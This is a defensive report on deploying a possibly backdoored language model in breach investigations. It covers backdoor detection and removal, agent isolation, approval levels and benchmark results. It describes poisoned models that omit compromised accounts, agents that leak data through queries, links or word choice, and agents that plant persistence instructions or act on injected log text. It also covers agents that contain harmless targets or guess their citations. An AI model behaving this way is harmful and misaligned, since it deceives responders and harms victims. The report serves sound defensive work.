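A model that already has one backdoor may learn another more quickly. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, turned this into a test. They start training the suspect model and a clean version of it to respond to a new artificial trigger, then compare their errors at the beginning. They call the suspect backdoored if

*L*clean − *L*suspect > τ,

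where *L* is each model's average error on the new task and τ is a threshold. A lower error means that the suspect finds the task easier. The comparison has to use the first few steps, since both models soon learn the new trigger.

The researchers planted nine backdoors in one copy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, then trained both that copy and a clean one on a new backdoor. The backdoored copy started with a clearly lower error, and the gap stayed about the same when they varied the number of earlier backdoors. They did not report how many backdoored and clean models the test would classify correctly in a larger collection.

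Familiarity could explain some of the gap, because the earlier backdoors and the new one came from the same set of examples. A better control would be a copy trained on similar text without any backdoors. The test also needs a clean version of the suspect model, and a team that had one it trusted could usually run that instead.

### The gap in scale

None of these studies came near the 753 billion weights of GLM-5.2:

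| Test | Largest model tested, in weights | GLM-5.2 is larger by about | What a team would need for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | 14 billion | 54 times | Software that records attention during a run |
| Comparison with an earlier version | 4 billion | 190 times | A trusted version with the same structure |
| Adapter statistics | 3 billion | 250 times | Hundreds of clean and poisoned GLM-5.2 adapters |
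| Output-to-input loop | 15 billion | 50 times | Only the running model |
| Learning another backdoor | 1 billion | 750 times | A clean version and enough hardware to train both |

The largest model in any of the detection studies cited here has 80 billion weights. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) used it to test probes, which look for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal activity. GLM-5.2 is more than nine times as large.

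These results don't show whether detection gets easier or harder as models get larger. A larger model can memorise more text, which might make the trigger easier to reconstruct, but it has also learned far more that has nothing to do with the backdoor. Memory requirements are easier to predict. Training all of a model's weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes for GLM-5.2. That is about 30 times what the quantised build needs to run, so a team that can run the model may have far too little memory to train it.

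### Tanveer's scanner trial

Tanveer combined several tests in one scanner. The scanner compares the weights with a clean copy if there is one, tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, and looks for unusual internal activity. It then puts the promising tokens into chat prompts and searches the answers for requests to run a program, download something or open a file, without carrying out any of them.

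If it finds a serious request of this kind, it labels the model BACKDOORED. Weaker evidence leads to SUSPICIOUS, and no evidence leads to CLEAN. Tanveer tried it on 22 models and variants of models, called artifacts, of which five had backdoors:

| True state | Labelled BACKDOORED | Labelled SUSPICIOUS | Labelled CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

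The scanner labelled all 17 sound models in this trial suspicious, along with one backdoored artifact. A team that admitted only models labelled CLEAN would have rejected every sound model, while a team that rejected only those labelled BACKDOORED would have admitted all 18. Rare tokens often make a healthy model behave oddly, and the scanner flags that behaviour as suspicious. Tanveer suggests that a person review the suspicious cases, which here would have meant reviewing 18 artifacts to find one backdoor.

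The BACKDOORED label is more useful because it comes with evidence an analyst can check. In a modified Llama model with 8 billion weights, for example, the scanner found six tokens that each led to a request to open the calculator. An analyst could enter the same tokens and see whether they led to the same request. The scans took between 7 and 146 seconds.

The trial probably makes the scanner look better than it is. Tanveer used these same artifacts to refine the rule for assigning labels, after earlier versions of the rule raised false alarms over harmless text such as a tutorial on encoding data. Some of the backdoored artifacts were related versions of one another. None of the scanned models that Tanveer names has more than about 8 billion weights.

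The scanner's main weakness for incident response is that it gives its strongest label only when it finds a request for action. A model that omitted a compromised account would make no such request, so it could be labelled SUSPICIOUS at most, like every clean model in the trial.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose that 1 per cent of the models a team might download have a backdoor. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. If a scanner labels a share *s* of backdoored models BACKDOORED and wrongly gives that label to a share *f* of clean ones, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a model without the label has a backdoor is

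*P*(backdoor | no label) = 0.01(1 − *s*) ÷ [0.01(1 − *s*) + 0.99(1 − *f*)].

If 100 of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 80 per cent of them and never flagged a clean model would miss 20. About 0.2 per cent of the 9,920 unflagged models would then have backdoors. If the backdoors were of an unfamiliar kind and the scanner caught only 40 per cent, it would miss 60, and the share would rise to about 0.6 per cent.

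These figures are reassuring mostly because the starting chance of a backdoor is low. If the model were instead a repackaged copy from an unknown account, the team might put that chance at 20 per cent. Among such copies that the better scanner did not label as backdoored, about 5 per cent would still have a backdoor. Checking where the files came from can therefore raise the team's confidence as much as a scan can.

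Tanveer's trial is too small to establish either rate. Catching four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. For false accusations, the highest rate that would still produce none among 17 clean models at least one time in 20 satisfies

(1 − *f*)¹⁷ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 0.16.

At that false-alarm rate, the scanner would wrongly flag about 1,580 of the 9,900 clean models while catching 80 of the 100 backdoored ones. Only about 5 per cent of the flagged models would be backdoored. Microsoft's 13 clean models produced no false alarms, but a sample that small is compatible with an even higher false-alarm rate, up to about 21 per cent. A team should therefore try to reproduce the hidden behaviour before discarding a flagged model.

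Running more scanners helps less than it might appear to. Two tests that each miss 20 per cent of backdoors would together miss 4 per cent only if their errors were unrelated. Most of these methods look for a fixed trigger or a fixed reply, so a backdoor with neither would probably escape several at once.

### A limit from cryptography

Petrowitsch and colleagues write that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, so no detector can catch them all. The main theoretical basis for this is *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which proves two results about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories.

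One proof shows that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. A tester who can only send inputs and observe outputs, and who lacks the attacker's secret key, can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. It does not show that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who could inspect the weights.

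The other result covers inspection of the weights, but only for certain simple networks in which a large part of the weights is random. Even someone with the complete network and its training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored network of this kind from a clean one. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems, including one called continuous learning with errors, are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

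GLM-5.2 differs from that kind of network because its developer adjusted the weights over many steps of training, and because it writes long texts instead of choosing a category. The theorems still rule out a scanner that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every model, but they do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor from inspection in a large language model, or that the backdoors in existing models are undetectable. A detectable backdoor can still do harm, since a team may not have the right test for it.

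### Replaying old incidents

Most published tests look for odd replies or dangerous commands, but a response team's more specific concern is whether the model will misread the team's own evidence. To test for this, the team can extend the earlier idea of changing the victim's name in the log of a known intrusion, using a set of old incidents and changing other features too. Closed internal cases are best, because a model may have learned the answers to famous cases from published reports.

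The team should run the exact build, harness and settings it plans to use in an emergency, on an isolated machine with fake credentials. It then changes one feature of each case at a time and keeps the correct answer the same:

- **Organisation names:** the team's own company, a customer and an invented company. The team changes the name everywhere, including in file paths and email addresses.
- **Dates:** the original date, today's date and a date several months ahead. The date in the instructions, the machine's clock and the times in the log should agree.
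- **Languages:** the languages that the team and its attackers are likely to use, in both the instructions and the log.
- **Tools:** no tools, read-only search and a simulated command line with write access.

Names and dates are on the list because both have triggered planted backdoors. Future dates matter because the team will use the model after approving it.

Twelve incidents, each in ten versions and run five times, would take

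12 × 10 × 5 = 600 runs.

A script can score most of the tests by counting the compromised accounts, addresses and entry points that the model missed. It should also record every command and attempted connection. The team should keep the score for each item, because an average can hide the fact that the model omits one account whenever the company's name is present.

The score can change without a backdoor, for example because the model reads one language less well than another. To help tell the difference, the team can run an unrelated model on the same cases. If both models miss more accounts in Arabic logs, the language is the more likely explanation. If only one model misses an account, and only under the company's real name, the team has a strong reason to investigate.

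The team can also check its test by running one of the five backdoored models that Petrowitsch and colleagues published through the same software, with and without the trigger. If the scoring script doesn't detect the difference, a good score for GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that it has no hidden behaviour.

With 60 runs of each version, the test would easily reveal a backdoor that fires almost every time. It could miss a subtle bias, such as the gaps of around ten percentage points in the studies of Chinese models' code. To detect a rise in missed accounts from 20 to 30 per cent reliably, a team would need about 290 independent runs of each version. Repeated runs of the same incident aren't fully independent, so adding new incidents is better than adding runs.

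The replay can only find triggers that occur in its cases. A test that changes one feature at a time would miss a backdoor that needs both a certain date and a certain tool, so the team should add some random combinations of features. Even then, the replay would probably miss a secret phrase that only the attacker knows. It is still the most useful of these tests for a response team, because it measures the errors that would damage an investigation and works on a model of any size the team can run.

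### Removing a backdoor by further training

A team that can't rule out a backdoor might try to remove it through further training without first finding it. Ordinary further training gave mixed results in the earlier experiments on persistence.

Rachapudi and colleagues report a more effective method. They first trained backdoored models on additional harmless material, then trained them to unlearn it, which also disrupted the backdoors. This cut the triggers' success rate from between 93 and 99 per cent to less than 1 per cent in all three models. Seven other methods left the rate between 13 and 60 per cent. The researchers list models with 7 to 8 billion weights in their results, but name 1-billion-weight versions of two of them when describing the set-up.

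The treatment raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 11 to 25 per cent on a collection of simple stories. The researchers did not test the models on long logs or programming, so a response team would have to measure the effect on its own work.

Removing parts of a model is another option, but results vary. When Tanveer set the least active 1 per cent of selected rows of weights to zero, the altered Phi-2 still printed its marker, but it stopped at 5 per cent. In an altered Llama model, 1 per cent was enough to stop the marker.

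In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could count how often it still worked. A team that suspects an unknown backdoor can't do this. If it retrains the model and sees nothing unusual, the backdoor may be gone, may never have existed, or may still be there with a trigger the team hasn't found. Further training may lower the risk, but the team can't tell by how much.

Retraining also produces a new model, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Retraining GLM-5.2 only to remove a possible backdoor would be hard to justify for most teams, given the hardware it requires. A team that fine-tunes its model on old cases anyway may gain some protection, and should then run the replay tests on the version it will use.

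## Limiting what the model and its agent can reach

No available test can rule out a hidden backdoor, so a response team should limit the damage the model could do. Matsuoka argues that this is easier than finding a backdoor. Finding one requires working out what billions of weights might do in every situation, while ordinary software can allow or block a particular deletion or network connection. These limits also help when the weights are sound but the model follows an instruction hidden in a log or in its stored notes.

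### An isolated deployment

The team can split the system into three parts. An inference server runs the model. The agent's tools run on a separate machine, the sandbox, which holds a copy of the evidence. A broker, which is a small program with fixed rules, sits between the sandbox and everything else. It passes on permitted requests and blocks the rest. The broker contains no language model, so text in a log cannot change its rules.

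| Measure | Harm it blocks | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, read-only evidence | The agent alters or deletes the original records | Copying takes time, and the copy goes out of date while the intruder is active |
| Placeholders for secrets | The model leaks or uses a working password or key | Placeholders can hide clues and prevent decoding |
| No egress | The agent uploads evidence or fetches commands | The agent cannot look anything up online or download tools |
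| Disposable machines | Malware or planted notes survive into the next job | The agent loses its useful notes too |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | The agent, or someone who steals its keys, enters other systems | A long job can stop when a key expires |
| Logs outside the agent's control | The agent hides what it did | The team has to store and protect a large, sensitive record |

A fixed program should replace the secrets before the model reads the evidence. It can calculate each placeholder from the secret:

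placeholder = type + first 12 characters of HMAC(*k*, secret)

HMAC is a hash that also depends on a key, *k*, which the team keeps outside the sandbox. The same password always produces the same placeholder, so the model can trace a password from the machine where the intruder stole it to the one where they used it. If the hash did not depend on a key, someone who obtained the placeholders could hash a list of common passwords and look for matches. The type, such as "cloud key" or "staff password", indicates to the model what kind of secret was replaced.

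The program can replace only the secrets it recognises. Most of the secrets at Hugging Face became visible only after decoding, so the program has to run again on whatever the agent's tools decode. It can also replace too much. If it treats every random-looking string as a password, it may remove the key that an intruder used to disguise stolen data, and the model then can't decode that data.

A decoding tool outside the sandbox can solve this. The model gives the tool the placeholder, the tool looks up the real key, and the replacement program removes secrets from the output before the model sees it. The tool should offer only a few fixed operations. If it ran whatever code the model wrote, a compromised model could write code that reverses a password, and the replacement program would probably not recognise the result.

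It is safer still to revoke each credential in the evidence as soon as the team finds it, because a revoked credential is useless to anyone who receives it. The team can't revoke patients' records or private messages, so it should leave them out of the copy unless the investigation needs them.

The team should block the sandbox's outbound traffic at a point outside the sandbox, so that an agent with full control of its own machine can't remove the block. The block has to cover domain look-ups as well as uploads, because a program can put data in a made-up name under an attacker's domain, and ordinary name servers can pass the look-up to the attacker's server. It also has to cover the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. In Cohere's test, the Qwen model's upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. Before loading any evidence, a responder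 should try each of these connections from inside the sandbox and confirm that they fail.

Matsuoka cites an experiment called AgentWorm that shows the value of disposable machines. A single malicious message could make an agent write instructions into its own startup file, and those instructions survived five restarts in all 90 persistence trials. When the researchers ran the agent in a temporary sandbox that could not write to the host's files, no attack completed the full infection chain.

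The team needs to replace only the sandbox after each job. It can leave the inference server running if the server keeps no record of earlier conversations and, like the sandbox, has no egress. This avoids reloading the model, which takes more than six minutes for a quantised GLM-5.2 of roughly 380 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second. A responder can save useful notes outside the sandbox and decide which ones the next agent receives.

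The agent should have its own identity, with permission to read only one case, and its credentials should expire when the job ends. The team should issue those credentials from a separate system, because the intruder may control the company's usual one. The intruder at Hugging Face, for example, made its own valid identity tokens.

Official guidance supports most of these measures but is more cautious about using an agent to investigate a breach. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend isolation, credentials that expire with the job, and no write access to logs. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Investigating a live breach is neither, so a team that took this advice literally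 could not do what Hugging Face did.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging in a statement after the Hugging Face intrusion, saying agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and add autonomy as their confidence grows. Placeholders and isolation reduce how much evidence is exposed, but they don't make an investigation low-risk, so a senior person should decide before an incident whether to accept the risk.

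NIST, the US standards agency, is still preparing more detailed advice. The project page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, lists planned security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but no draft of either.

### Four levels of authority

In separate guidance for cyber defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that an AI system can create new attack paths through excessive access, untrusted inputs or automated actions without safeguards. An agent that investigates intrusions has to read untrusted input, so the team has to concentrate on its access and actions. It can do this by giving the agent one of four levels of authority:

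| Level | What a compromised model could do | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read and summarise | Omit, invent or distort findings, or hide data in its text | The incident lead approves the evidence it may read, and a responder reviews the summary before anyone acts on it |
| 2. Run analysis tools on copies | Also damage the working copy, falsify results or attack the sandbox | The lead approves a list of tools for the case, but not each command |
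| 3. Propose changes | Also present a harmful change as routine, or overwhelm reviewers with requests | A responder approves each exact change |
| 4. Change live systems | Also lock out staff, cut off services or destroy data | People set narrow limits in advance and approve anything high-impact or hard to reverse |

Suppose the model in the earlier hospital example does detect the twelfth account, which belongs to the backup program. It finds that the intruder used the account from the IP address 203.0.113.40. The responders consider disabling the account and blocking the address.

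At level 1, the model reports the account, the address and the relevant log lines. A responder reads the lines and makes the changes by hand. A compromised model could name the wrong account, but nothing happens to that account until a person acts.

At level 2, the agent can also search the copied logs for other traffic from the address. It might find that forty staff at a clinic share the address and would lose access if the hospital blocked it. A compromised agent could leave this out or delete the evidence from its working copy, but it still couldn't reach the firewall.

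At level 3, the agent fills in a form with the action, the target, the duration and the supporting log lines. The broker fetches those lines from the original evidence, so the responder doesn't have to rely on the model's quotations. It also checks a list of what depends on each account. Here it would warn that disabling the account would stop the nightly backups, and the responder might change the account's password instead.

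The broker then makes the change with a credential that the agent never receives. It should accept only the exact change the responder approved, and recheck the permission when it acts. The joint guidance describes how an attacker can exploit systems that check permissions once at startup and keep relying on the result.

Exact values matter because a dangerous request can look routine. In firewall notation, 203.0.113.40/32 means one address, 203.0.113.0/24 means 256, and 0.0.0.0/0 means every IPv4 address. A tired responder might approve blocking 0.0.0.0/0 without realising it would cut the hospital off. The broker can refuse any range larger than a single address.

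At level 4, the agent can act without waiting for approval. The team might let it block up to ten single addresses an hour, for no more than a day each, and suspend a few ordinary staff accounts for an hour. It could block 203.0.113.40 immediately, which would cut off the clinic if nobody had noticed that the address was shared. The backup account should be on a protected list, along with the accounts of the responders, emergency administrators and logging systems, so the request involving it would still go to a person.

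Speed is the main argument for level 4. On its busiest day, the intruder at Hugging Face took 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, it could take another 27 while a responder spent five minutes deciding whether to block it. But a team can also respond quickly with a fixed program that cuts off a machine when a particular alarm goes off, which requires no trust in a model. With externally trained weights, level 3 is a sensible limit for most changes, and level 4 should cover only narrow actions that the team can quickly undo.

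Requiring approval slows the response, and a compromised agent can exploit it. If an agent proposes 200 changes and each takes two minutes to check, a responder needs almost seven hours. A compromised agent could deliberately submit that many and hide a harmful one among them. The broker should therefore limit the number of open requests and group duplicates. The joint guidance also suggests requiring several agents to agree before a moderately important action. This adds little protection if they all run on the same weights, because they would share any backdoor.

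The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Matsuoka makes a similar point about permissions in general. A list of forbidden actions in the model's instructions is not a reliable control, because the model has to interpret and follow it. In the AgentWorm experiments, the most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent.

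Controls outside the model can also block useful work. Matsuoka describes CaMeL, a system that separates a user's instructions from the untrusted material an agent reads and restricts where that material can go. It completed 67 per cent of the tasks in an agent benchmark while keeping its security guarantee. Before an incident, a team should find out which of its tasks fail under such restrictions, since people under pressure are likely to switch off a control that blocks their work.

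### Closing every route with a cut set

Matsuoka uses defensive cut sets to work out which controls are enough. A defensive cut set is a group of controls that together close every route to a particular harm. It is minimal if removing any one control would reopen a route.

Suppose the hospital wants to prevent its agent from causing a permanent loss of the backups. The agent might try to delete them because of something in its weights (*W*), a planted note in its memory or harness (*M*), or a prompt injection in a log (*P*). In each case, the deletion succeeds only if the agent has the authority to delete backups (*A*), and the loss is permanent only if the hospital has no other copy (*N*). With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or",

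permanent loss = (*W* ∧ *A* ∧ *N*) ∨ (*M* ∧ *A* ∧ *N*) ∨ (*P* ∧ *A* ∧ *N*).

The minimal cut sets are

{*A*}, {*N*} and {*W*, *M*, *P*}.

The hospital can close all three routes by denying the agent authority over the backups or by keeping another copy that the agent can't reach. A perfect scan of the weights would rule out *W* but leave *M* and *P*. To prevent the loss through scanning, the hospital would also have to guarantee that the agent's memory, its harness and every log it reads contain no harmful instruction, which would be much harder than removing the agent's permission to delete backups.

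Matsuoka's own model concerns destruction across many agents at once. Six conditions are common to every route. A harmful rule exists, survives until someone needs it and meets its trigger. The agents then have the authority to act and targets they can damage, and the defenders fail to contain the damage or recover. If *C* stands for all six together, the event is

*C* ∧ [(*R*release ∧ *R*trigger) ∨ (*R*seed ∧ *R*trigger) ∨ *R*peer].

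The bracketed terms describe how the attack reaches enough agents. The rule can arrive in a released model or plug-in (*R*release), or an attacker can plant it later, for example in a shared memory (*R*seed). In both cases, a trigger must also reach the agents (*R*trigger). Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack to one another (*R*peer).

Defenders need to prevent only one of the six common conditions. If they can't prevent any of them, they have to block either both the spread of triggers and the spread between agents, or all three of release, later planting and spread between agents. Scanning released weights can help with release, but even after a perfect scan, the rule could still spread through later planting or between agents.

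Matsuoka's analysis assumes that each control blocks its condition completely and that it accounts for every route. An administrator's password left in the sandbox, for example, could restore a permission that the team thought it had removed. In 2026, several test environments failed to contain capable models. The hospital should therefore use two independent controls, removing the agent's permission and keeping an offline copy, so that one mistake would not be enough to lose the backups.

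### Looking up an attacker's address without open egress

Investigators often check their findings against threat intelligence, which is published information about attackers' addresses, files and methods. Giving the agent a web browser to look this up would undo the egress block. Instead, the team can download whole collections of threat intelligence on another machine and copy them into the sandbox. The agent can then search them freely, although the local copy may not include an address the attacker started using that morning.

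For anything missing from the local copy, the broker can query one approved service. The choice of query can itself leak data. An address of the usual kind contains 32 bits, so a model that can look up any address it likes can pass 32 bits of a secret to someone watching the queries. If the broker accepts only addresses that appear in the evidence, and there are 1,000 of them, each look-up can carry at most

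log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

Better still, a fixed script can extract all 1,000 addresses and look them up in sorted order. The model then chooses neither the addresses nor their order, so it can't use the queries to send a message. The service's operator still learns which addresses the team is investigating, and an attacker who can see the queries might realise that someone has noticed the intrusion.

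The broker should return only fixed fields, such as a risk score and the date of the last report, because a free-text comment from an outside service could contain a prompt injection. The broker can look up a file's hash instead of uploading the file, which might contain the victim's name or stolen data.

### Running a malware sample

The agent should never run suspected malware in its own sandbox, where the malware could alter the evidence copy or the agent's tools. Instead, the agent can give the broker the sample's ID, and a separate machine can run the sample and return a record of the files the sample changed and the connections it attempted. This machine should have no real credentials or shared folders, and the team should erase it after every run.

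A simulated internet lets the sample make connections without reaching any outside system. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a test machine or can't reach its real server, so a lack of activity doesn't prove that a program is harmless. If the analysts need a real connection, a specialist can run the sample on an entirely separate network, without the agent.

The record of a run is also untrusted input and could contain fake system messages like those in the macOS program that SentinelLABS analysed. The broker can pass on file names, addresses and times as separate fields and hold back long strings of text until an analyst has reviewed them.

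### Opening a report with live links

A report written by the model can leak data after it leaves the sandbox. The model might link to an image on an outside server and put part of a stolen key in the image's address. When a responder opens the report on an office computer, the computer fetches the image and sends that part of the key to whoever runs the server. Neither the model nor the sandbox needs an internet connection for this.

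Matsuoka describes a related flaw called EchoLeak, which researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker's email could cause the assistant to retrieve a company's internal material and encode it in an outgoing request, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers that had used it.

The broker should convert reports to plain text and remove images, scripts and hidden fields. It should also make addresses unclickable, for example by replacing each full stop with "dot". The responders lose some formatting and have to restore the addresses before loading them into a firewall. They should do that with a fixed program, since using the model would give it another chance to change the addresses.

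### Protecting the logs and the backups

If the team later finds a fault in the model, it will need a record of what the agent did. Matsuoka recommends recording the model version, prompts, tool descriptions, proposed actions, the broker's decisions, network destinations and results. The broker and the sandbox's host should write these records, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. They should send the records to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones.

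A chain of hashes makes later changes visible. If *r*ₙ is the newest record, the logging system calculates

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ),

where ‖ means that it joins the previous hash and the new record end to end. Changing an old record changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the logging system could recalculate the whole chain, so the team should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system or write it down. The chain doesn't prevent deletion, which is why the team also needs a second copy of the log.

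The joint guidance gives an example of how ordinary permissions can let an agent destroy evidence. An organisation lets an agent install updates and write to files across the system. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Complete logs are also sensitive, because they may contain secrets that the replacement program missed, as well as the model's account of how the intruder got in. The team should restrict who can read them and decide in advance how long to keep them.

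Backups need even stricter separation. Matsuoka recommends that ordinary agents have no access to the backup system's accounts, that no agent be able to shorten how long backups are kept, and that at least one copy be offline or under separate administration. If responders need an old backup, for example to find out when a malicious file first appeared, they can restore it to a separate machine and give the agent a read-only copy.

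The hospital can't free storage quickly by deleting protected backups, and an offline copy may be a day or a week old. A backup can also contain the fault that the team is trying to remove. If it includes the agent's memory or startup files, restoring everything could bring back a planted instruction. The team should rebuild those files from approved originals and test that it can restore the hospital's other data without them.

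### Findings, patches and rules that leave the sandbox

For the most sensitive work, Matsuoka recommends a model with a fixed hash on an isolated network, with access only to internal information and a one-way exit whose output people review. Matsuoka considers this much safer than an unrestricted model that the team trusts, whatever its source. The exit is necessary because the investigation is only useful if people can act on its results.

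Even perfect isolation doesn't stop responders from acting on a false finding, so they have to check each finding against the evidence first.

Patches and detection rules carry a similar risk, since a faulty one can still work in a quick demonstration. The team should treat them like code from an unknown contributor. Someone who understands the system should review them, and the team should test them against the attack and variations on it, then try them on a few machines before wider use.

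A model can also hide data in a report's choice of words, as the TrojanStego experiment showed, and removing links and images doesn't remove that data. A responder can limit this risk by extracting the accounts, times and addresses into a fixed form, then writing the explanation from scratch. That takes longer than forwarding the model's summary, so a team might do it only for reports that people outside the organisation will read.

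## Checking the model's findings during the investigation

Even a model without a backdoor misses compromised accounts and flags the wrong machines. A planted error may look exactly like an ordinary one, so responders need to know how often models make mistakes in this work before they can tell whether theirs is doing unusually badly.

### How often models miss things

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 25 practice incidents from platforms that train junior security analysts. Their benchmark, SIABENCH, gives a model the evidence files, a command line with forensic tools and a series of questions, 229 in all. The researchers reworded the questions so that they no longer gave away what had happened. For example, they asked whether there was any evidence of scanning, and if so from where, instead of asking which address had scanned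 the network.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82 per cent of the questions per incident, but got every answer right in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81 per cent and got every answer right in five. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, averaged 49 per cent and got every answer right in one.

An incident has about nine questions. If errors were independent, a model that is right 82 per cent of the time would answer all nine correctly with probability

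0.82⁹ ≈ 0.17.

Claude completed 32 per cent of the incidents, partly because errors tend to cluster. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic will also get the later questions about that document wrong. Responders should therefore check the earliest steps in a model's account first.

A model with high accuracy can also miss a real attack. In a separate SIABENCH test, GPT-5 correctly sorted 34 of 35 alerts into real attacks and false alarms, but its one mistake was to dismiss one of only five real attacks.

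*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real investigation in July. The researchers broke into ten of their own cloud servers, then gave agents a copy of each disk and the alerts from a security product. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert, and the rest left only changes on the disk. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the 23 tested.

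Three language models graded the agents' reports against 280 checkpoints, with separate scores for detecting problems and planning repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79 per cent for detection and 66 per cent for planning. GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model that Hugging Face used, scored 76 and 59, ahead of every model from OpenAI and Google. No model found and fixed everything on any server. Opus 4.7 refused to work on one server, which a malicious software package had infected, and its average excludes that server.

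The models were worse at finding persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder survive a restart or a cleanup. A typical one is a scheduled task that reinstalls the malware. The average detection score was 59 per cent for these mechanisms and 75 per cent for malicious files, processes and addresses. A written routine from experienced responders raised Opus 4.7's score on persistence from 68 to 88 per cent. But the same routine lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on one server, probably because the model stopped searching once it had checked the places the routine listed.

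### Containment of the wrong target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) tested what happens when a model can also act on its findings. In this simulation, an attacker steals a password through a fake email, moves to another machine and tries to copy data out. The defending model has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts. It can also isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account.

GPT-5.2 took a containment action in all 40 of its episodes. In 33 of them, or 82.5 per cent, at least one action hit a harmless target. Barnes calls this share of episodes the false-positive rate. With only 40 episodes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67 to 93 per cent. Counting individual actions, the model took roughly 43 wrong ones for every 100 right ones. On average it first acted at step 4, and it had fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5 per cent of its actions.

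Barnes extended the test to eight models in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Episodes with a containment action, of 40 | Episodes with a wrong action, of 40 | Rate of acting on disguised planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (open-weight) | 37 | 26 | 15% |
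| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 21 | 18 | 25% |

Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look the most careful mainly because they often did nothing. When Kimi did act, it acted against a harmless target in 18 of 21 episodes, a slightly higher share than GPT-5.2's. Sonnet 4.5 took no action in 15 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all of them.

The last column covers planted text that looked like a security advisory or a log entry. Barnes counted an attack as successful when the model's command included a name that appeared only in the planted text. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions worked in at most 7.5 per cent of cases. The most capable models were not the most resistant to the disguised text, so a team can't infer resistance from a good score on other tasks.

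The test settings may have made the models look worse than they would in a real deployment. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Barnes capped each reply at 600 tokens and did not set how much the models should reason before replying. The test also has no results from human analysts for comparison.

### Newer scores, including GLM-5.2's

Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai have released newer models since these tests, and the providers have retired two of the models in SIABENCH. The scores are therefore a starting point, and a team should test its model on its own past cases.

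*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 itself in August. The study measured how well six model set-ups could reconstruct the order of events in 69 cases built from recorded attacks, with 849 known steps in all. The best set-up handled only 39.6 per cent of the steps correctly at every stage, from finding the evidence to placing it in the sequence.

The models missed many attack steps because they never opened the evidence for them. On the longest attacks with the fullest logs, GLM-5.2 opened evidence for 77 per cent of the steps with its reasoning mode on and 52 per cent with it off, while GPT-5.5 opened evidence for 72 per cent. When the logs contained little besides the attack, GLM-5.2 with reasoning on opened evidence for 97 per cent. Each of these averages covers only five cases, but the gap between GLM-5.2's two modes is a good reason to turn reasoning on.

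The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests and found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. A team that uses an open-weight model for incident response therefore gives up some capability, but both open-weight and closed models commonly make ordinary errors.

### From each claim to a log entry

The harness should give every log entry an ID before the model reads it and require the model to cite IDs for each claim. The broker can then show the original entries next to each claim, as it does for proposed changes. Liu and colleagues' software automates part of this checking by removing citations to evidence the agent never opened, then dropping any step that has no citations left.

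Even when a model cites a real ID, the entry may not support the claim. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily a correct answer can hide this. The researchers used saved records of AI agents working in a simulated bank and asked two other models which earlier record an agent had cited for a value such as an account number. The agents cited records by short labels such as "in-3", and in one version of the test the researchers withheld the table that linked labels to records.

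In 28 cases, the answer depended on the missing table, so a reader should have said that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet named a source in 26 of them and was right in 22. A test that scored only correctness would have counted those 22 guesses as findings. In an investigation, the four wrong guesses would look the same as the others. The reviewer should therefore check whether the cited entries establish the claim without the model's explanation, and mark it as a guess if they don't.

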